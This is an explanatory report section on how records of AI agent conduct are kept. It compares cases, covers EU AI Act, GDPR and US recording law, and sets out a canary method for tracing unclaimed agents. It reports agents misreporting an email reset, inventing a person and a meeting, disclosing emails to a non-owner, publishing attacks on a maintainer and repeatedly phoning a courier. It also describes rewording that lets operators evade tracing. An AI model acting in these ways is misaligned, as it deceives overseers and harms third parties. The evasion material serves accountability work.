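404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the technology site Ars Technica withdrew its article on the case because AI had fabricated quotations in it. 404 Media also called MJ Rathbun an "alleged" AI agent and recalled that much of the activity on Moltbook had plainly come from humans pretending to be AI. The operator's later statement makes a complete hoax less likely, but the operator is anonymous and has an interest in how the story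 is told.

### The courier's complaint

Shambaugh and Pike could publish their complaints to a large audience, but the courier in Bengaluru whom the assistant Faff kept phoning could complain only to the customer, Mohammed Sanjeed. Sanjeed learned about the calls from the courier, even though he works in agent monitoring. According to Mint, he works for Honeyhive AI, whose platform lets companies observe and evaluate AI agents.

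The complaint shows more directly than a count of calls could that the calls were disturbing the courier's work, but it establishes little else. Mint cites no call log and no statement from Faff, and it has the courier's words only through Sanjeed. The phrase "every single minute" could mean five calls or fifty. Some of these services also employ people, so the article leaves it unclear whether software placed every call.

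Faff or its phone company could presumably have settled the question about the number in a few minutes. Mint describes a similar gap at Instinct, a competing assistant. A user shared screenshots in which the assistant appeared to describe someone else's financial document. The founder, Noah Shinn, answered that the assistant had made the document up, but did not explain how he knew. If he was right, nobody's data had leaked. The user could not check this, and if the document was real, its owner may never have heard of the incident.

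### The cases side by side

| Case | Administrator | Who was contacted | Record | Who read it, and when | What it established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash's email reset | Chris | Shapira, a non-owner | Chats, session transcript, mailbox | Chris, after the reset | The message had survived, contrary to Ash's report |
| Emails given to a non-owner | Chris | A researcher | Chats and the files sent | The researchers, during the study | Who asked and what Ash disclosed |
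| Doug and Mira | Andy | Shapira, a non-owner | Summaries in a shared channel | The other agent, during the same exchange | Mira had complied with a request that Doug refused |
| Project Vend | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Shop customers and Andon Labs; "Sarah" did not exist | Slack messages and the assistant's notes | Employees of both companies, during the exchanges and afterwards | The assistant had invented a person and a meeting |
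| Heifer International | Sage | Heifer, then other charities | Emails, stated reasoning, memory | Tekofsky, by 21 November 2025 | Two refusals had become an endorsement |
| Rob Pike | Sage | Pike and other programmers | Public transcripts | Willison, by the next day | Where the address came from and how the model sent the email |
| matplotlib | An anonymous operator | Shambaugh | Code proposal, comments, blog posts | Shambaugh, soon after publication | What the agent published, but not who had instructed it |
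| Courier in Bengaluru | Sanjeed | The courier | None published | Nobody, as far as Mint reports | That the courier complained about repeated calls |

These cases are a poor guide to how often assistants cause trouble. People wrote about them because they were alarming or funny, and routine successes go unreported. The laboratory study doesn't supply a rate either, because its researchers were trying to cause failures and did not document every unsuccessful attempt. Several of them tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. In the courier case, there is no figure for how many errands Faff completes without a complaint.

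However, this selection of cases probably makes the records look better than they usually are. Anthropic, Sage and the laboratory all ran experiments that they meant to describe in public, so they kept far more records than a shop owner would and had staff who wanted to read them. The evidence about what the administrator knew is weakest in the two cases from ordinary life, matplotlib and the courier.

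Harm that nobody notices doesn't appear in case reports. Pike, Shambaugh and the courier each knew that something had happened to them, but people usually don't know when an assistant has shown their private emails to a stranger, so they can't complain. A collection of complaints will therefore contain many unwanted calls and emails and few disclosures, however common each actually is.

Some of the models are also old. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was several generations behind by the autumn of 2026, and a newer model might never invent someone like Sarah. But a reader who has only the assistant's notes can't tell a rare invention from an ordinary entry, whichever model wrote them.

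Finally, each account depends on whoever kept the record and chose what to release. Anthropic and Sage deserve credit for describing the failures of their own model and project, but outsiders can check Sage's account far more fully. Willison could test it because the transcripts were already on Sage's website, while readers have only Anthropic's word that Claudius's meeting never took place.

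## Legal duties to record and the rights of those recorded

Most of the records in these cases existed because a laboratory or company chose to keep them, but the law sometimes requires or restricts such records. The European Union's AI Act will require logs for some AI systems. Data protection law limits what these logs may contain and lets the people mentioned in them ask for their data. In several US states, it is illegal to record a phone call without the other person's consent.

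### Logs under the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. The recorded events must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and must support monitoring by the provider and the organisation using it. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the times of each use and the people who verified a match. It sets no minimum fields for conversations, so it is unclear how much of a promise or an objection a log would have to preserve.

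*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation, oversight and repair. In the invented call to the clinic, an ordinary log would show Maria's assistant accepting a fee, but a reader would have to work out whether she had delegated that decision.

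Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and "deployers", the Act's term for those who use an AI system under their own authority, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* includes an exception where other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months would be long enough to cover a customer's complaint in March about a call in January.

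An assistant can be high-risk because of its use or because it is a safety component of a regulated product. The listed uses include recruitment, credit scoring and the sorting of emergency calls. An assistant that interviews and ranks job applicants would therefore be high-risk, but one that only schedules the interviews probably would not, because the Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks as long as the system does not profile people.

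Most personal assistants are probably not subject to the logging duties, because booking a dentist or selling a bed is not a listed use. They rarely qualify through the product route either, since under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a system intended only for user assistance or convenience does not have a safety function. Private users are also outside the definition of a deployer. However, a business may take on the duties of a provider if it gives a general-purpose assistant a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants.

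None of these logging duties applies yet. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recruitment assistant sold in November 2027 could run for years without these logs. But if its provider replaced the underlying model several times, the provider might find it hard to argue that the design had not changed significantly.

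The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to keep data it needs to check their compliance. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Office is responsible for systems whose provider also supplies the underlying model. These would presumably include OpenAI's dots and Anthropic's Duet if the companies offered them in the EU. Such an order could prevent the routine deletion of a log, but a person with a complaint cannot issue one.

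### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and is not limited to high-risk systems. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this to agents that make bookings, handle correspondence or negotiate. An agent must disclose both that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

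The exemption for personal use covers the user's duties but not the provider's. If Maria lived in the EU, she would have no duty under the Act to warn the receptionist, but the company that provides her assistant would have to build it to give that warning.

The European Commission expects an AI system to disclose that it is an AI in a spoken statement at the start of a phone call. A tone, a vague word such as "assistant" or a notice in the terms and conditions is not enough. An email could have a label at the top. One prominent notice is usually enough, with reminders in riskier settings such as complaints handling, but the system must also say that it is an AI if someone asks. Muse's call to a Volvo dealership, in which it did not explicitly identify itself as an AI, would probably fall short of this standard.

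Under the guidelines, an agent should also disclose itself to the person instructing it at key steps, including reporting, and when it relies on the output of other AI systems. If the clinic had used an AI receptionist, the agent should arguably have disclosed this in Maria's summary.

Some third parties get little from Article 50. The guidelines exclude transcription tools, so the rule does not require that people in a meeting be told about a silent AI note-taker. Nor does it require a human caller, such as one of Meta's contractors, to reveal that he is human. The duty to disclose also does not include a duty to keep proof of the disclosure. If the receptionist says nobody told her she was talking to an AI, and the provider has deleted its record of the call, a regulator may not be able to tell who is right. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, but they do not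 compensate her.

### A third party's words as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, whether or not that person supplied it. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are both the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, the sentence "The receptionist agreed to waive the fee" in an activity summary is personal data about the receptionist, even if she never agreed to anything. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, so she could ask for a correction.

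The controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data, needs a lawful basis for doing so. Consent is one, but people can refuse or withdraw it. A contract with a customer can justify processing the data needed for her order, but the receptionist at the clinic has no contract with Maria. A company will therefore often rely on its legitimate interests. It must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue that interest, and show that the other person's interests do not outweigh its own. Proving what both sides agreed is a plausible interest. Keeping an hour of small talk to improve a voice model would be much harder to justify. A company needs a further legal ground to process health information, such as its assistant's record that a colleague is ill.

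Data minimisation limits the record to what its purpose requires, and storage limitation restricts how long the controller may keep it in a form that identifies people. A short summary fits these principles better than a full recording, but only if it is accurate and sufficient for its purpose. It would not be sufficient in a dispute about exact words.

The controller must also tell people who is collecting their data, for what purpose and for how long. The European Commission says that Article 50 leaves these duties unchanged, so an assistant that says only "I am an AI calling for Maria" has not given a complete privacy notice.

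Maria herself would probably owe the receptionist nothing under the GDPR, because the law exempts purely personal or household activity, such as moving one's own medical appointment. But in *Ryneš* (2014), the Court of Justice refused to apply the exemption to a security camera on a family home that also filmed the street. An assistant that answers customers for a freelance business would not qualify either.

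The exemption does not extend to the provider. A provider that handles the call only on Maria's instructions is likely to be a processor, with limited duties to the receptionist. If it also uses the call to improve its own product, it becomes a controller for that purpose and has to answer the receptionist's requests. In a January 2026 report, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which applies a very similar law, said organisations are responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they deploy. It also warned against setting purposes so broadly that an agent processes more data than it needs.

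### Recording calls in the United States

US federal law allows one party to a call to record it, unless the purpose is criminal or otherwise wrongful. Most states have a similar one-party rule. About a dozen, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, require everyone's consent for at least some conversations.

An assistant that phones across state lines may have to follow the stricter state's recording law. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), a brokerage's employees in Georgia, where only one party to a call has to consent, recorded calls with clients in California. California's Supreme Court applied California's stricter law. It also said that a business can comply by announcing the recording at the start of the call, since the other person can then decide whether to continue. By that reasoning, Muse's notice that it was transcribing may well be enough if it came at the start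 of the call.

One-party consent is hard to apply when the consenting person is not on the call. A court might treat the assistant's part in the call as Maria's own, or it might regard the company that runs the assistant as an outsider listening in. Lawsuits over AI products in California have depended on a similar question.

In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu sued Google, whose software transcribed the calls and suggested replies to the companies' employees. Google argued that it was only supplying a tool, like a tape recorder. In February 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. She read California's wiretapping law as applying to Google if it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it did so. She did not decide whether Google had broken the law.

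*Taylor v. ConverseNow* involved a system closer to the assistants discussed here, because the AI itself spoke with the caller. A woman phoned a Domino's restaurant to order pizza and reached ConverseNow's AI system. In August 2025 another judge of the same court let her wiretapping claim proceed, again because the company could allegedly use the calls for its own purposes.

Justin Brewer's suit against Otter.ai, also filed in August 2025, concerns a note-taking program. Brewer, who had no Otter account, alleges that the program recorded him without his consent in an online meeting, and that the company used such recordings to train its AI. According to the complaint, Otter leaves it to its account holders to get permission from the other participants. Providers of personal assistants may want to do the same, but when an assistant makes a phone call, its user is not on the line to ask for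 permission.

California law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so a thousand unlawful recordings could cost $5 million. The capability test gives providers a reason to block their own access to customers' conversations, as Meta plans to do with Muse Confidential VM.

### The customer's screenshot

Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada, decided in February 2024, depended on a record he had made himself. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, he asked a chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. The same answer linked to a page on which the airline ruled out such requests after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

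Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and an Air Canada employee had acknowledged by email that the chatbot's words were misleading. The airline presumably had far more information about why the chatbot gave that answer, but it told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal nothing about the nature of the system. Moffatt didn't need that information to establish negligent misrepresentation. The screenshot proved what the chatbot had said, and he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that he had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money.

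Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

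The decision does not settle whether Maria must pay a $60 fee that her assistant accepted, because it does not bind other courts and concerned a company's own chatbot. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all US states have adopted, a person and an electronic agent can form a contract, so the clinic could argue that she owes the fee. The assistant's provider may also be liable. In July 2024, a federal court in *Mobley v. Workday* let a discrimination claim proceed against a company that sold software for screening job applicants, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent.

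If Moffatt had asked his question by phone, he would have had no screenshot. A recording held by the airline could have supported him, but only if the airline had kept it and handed it over.

### Tracing an agent to an account

Moffatt knew whom to sue, but a person harmed by an agent that nobody has claimed may not. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way to find the account behind such an agent using "canaries", distinctive pieces of content that an authority places where the agent will read them.

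1. Someone affected by the agent reports it to an authority such as the police.
2. The authority answers the agent's email or message and includes, for example, a made-up reference number. If it cannot contact the agent, it has to predict which page or person the agent will visit next and place the canary there.
3. The authority notes when the agent read the canary. It sends the canary and a narrow time window to every participating model vendor.
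4. Each vendor searches the model inputs of all sessions active in that window.
5. A vendor that finds matches ranks them and looks up the accounts. It can warn or suspend a customer, or give the result to the authority for an investigation.

In the paper's conversation tests, the search found every reference code. A passage the agent had already read can also serve as a canary if it is long and unusual enough, so an email from the person who complained might work if the vendor still had the log.

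Codes are less reliable on the phone because speech recognition can garble them, and a fraudster can have software reword every message before the model sees it. The paper therefore also uses "semantic" canaries, which are properties such as the caller's mood, topic or way of speaking. Each is common, so the authority secretly picks a combination. With 30 properties to choose from, there are 142,506 possible sets of five. If K is the secret set and F the set of properties the vendor detects in a session, the session matches when

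|F ∩ K| ≥ m

that is, when at least m of the secret properties appear in it. The next table gives results for sets of five, where m was 3 for conversations and 4 for the other two settings.

| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after the operator targets known properties | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
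| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

An error rate of 1.5 percent is high for a search of this kind. If 10,000 other conversations were active in the window, about 150 of them would match by mistake. A stricter rule, requiring six of nine properties to match, would cut the false matches to about 20 but find only 79 percent of the marked conversations. A match gives an investigator somewhere to start but would be poor evidence against anyone by itself. A small language model wrote the conversations, so the error rates with real customers could be different.

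An operator who knows the list of properties can sometimes avoid detection. In a test with nine properties, targeted rewriting reduced the share of conversations found from 100 to 84.7 percent. It also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages, details that an agent running a scam would probably need.

The method cannot trace a model that runs on the operator's own computer, and it depends on vendors to search their logs honestly. The anonymous operator whose agent attacked a matplotlib maintainer had switched the agent between several models, so an authority might have had to ask several vendors. The account may also belong to an intermediary. If the assistant service Faff buys its model from another company, a search of that company's logs would lead to Faff, and only Faff's records could identify the customer. Even then, the match would not show who told the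 agent to do what it did.

### Keeping records and deleting them

The AI Act lets data protection law override its six-month minimum for keeping logs, so it conflicts with the GDPR less directly than one might expect. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes that minimum as a legal baseline for retention schedules. The Act sets no such minimum for assistants that are not high-risk, such as one that books a restaurant or answers a customer's question about a refund. For these assistants, the GDPR pushes towards earlier deletion unless the company can justify keeping the record. A company may also be able to satisfy both laws with a log of only times and error codes, which would be of little use in a dispute about a promise.

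Courts can override routine deletion. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to erase. The order came in a copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers had brought against the company. It helped those who needed evidence but reduced the privacy of many users who had nothing to do with the dispute. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended in September 2025.

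Article 18 of the GDPR lets a person ask a controller to keep data about her that it no longer needs, if she needs the data for a legal claim. The controller must then store the data but can do little else with it without her consent. This would preserve the record of one disputed call without preserving everyone else's, provided she asks before it is deleted. A signed record of the kind Kainan and Hershman propose would not replace this right, because a signature does not prevent deletion.

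### What an affected person can obtain

In the EU, a customer who has dealt with a company's assistant can ask the company for a copy of her personal data. The company normally has to answer within a month, or within three if the request is complex. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data, and must include extracts from documents if she needs them to exercise her rights. She may therefore get the relevant part of a transcript, not just the company's description of it.

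The right of access can also cover event logs. In the *Pankki S* case, also in 2023, a customer of a Finnish bank wanted to know who had looked at his data. The court held that he was entitled to know when and why his data had been consulted, but normally not which employees had done so. Applied to an assistant, the ruling could let customers learn when and why it used their data. The company must also protect other people, so it might black out a passage about Maria's psychiatrist before sending a transcript to the receptionist.

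The receptionist's position is worse when the administrator is a private person. Maria is probably exempt from the GDPR, and the provider may answer that it only processes the call on her behalf. The provider may also be unable to find a stranger in its users' records. The GDPR lets a controller refuse access if it can show that it cannot identify the person making the request, unless that person supplies more information. Writing down the time, both phone numbers and any reference number during the call would help with identification.

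The United States has no general federal right of this kind. California gives its residents a right to request their data from larger businesses, but elsewhere a person may have to sue before she can demand the records. Few people would do that over a $60 fee. A small-claims tribunal is cheaper, but she would probably have only the records she had saved herself, as Moffatt did.
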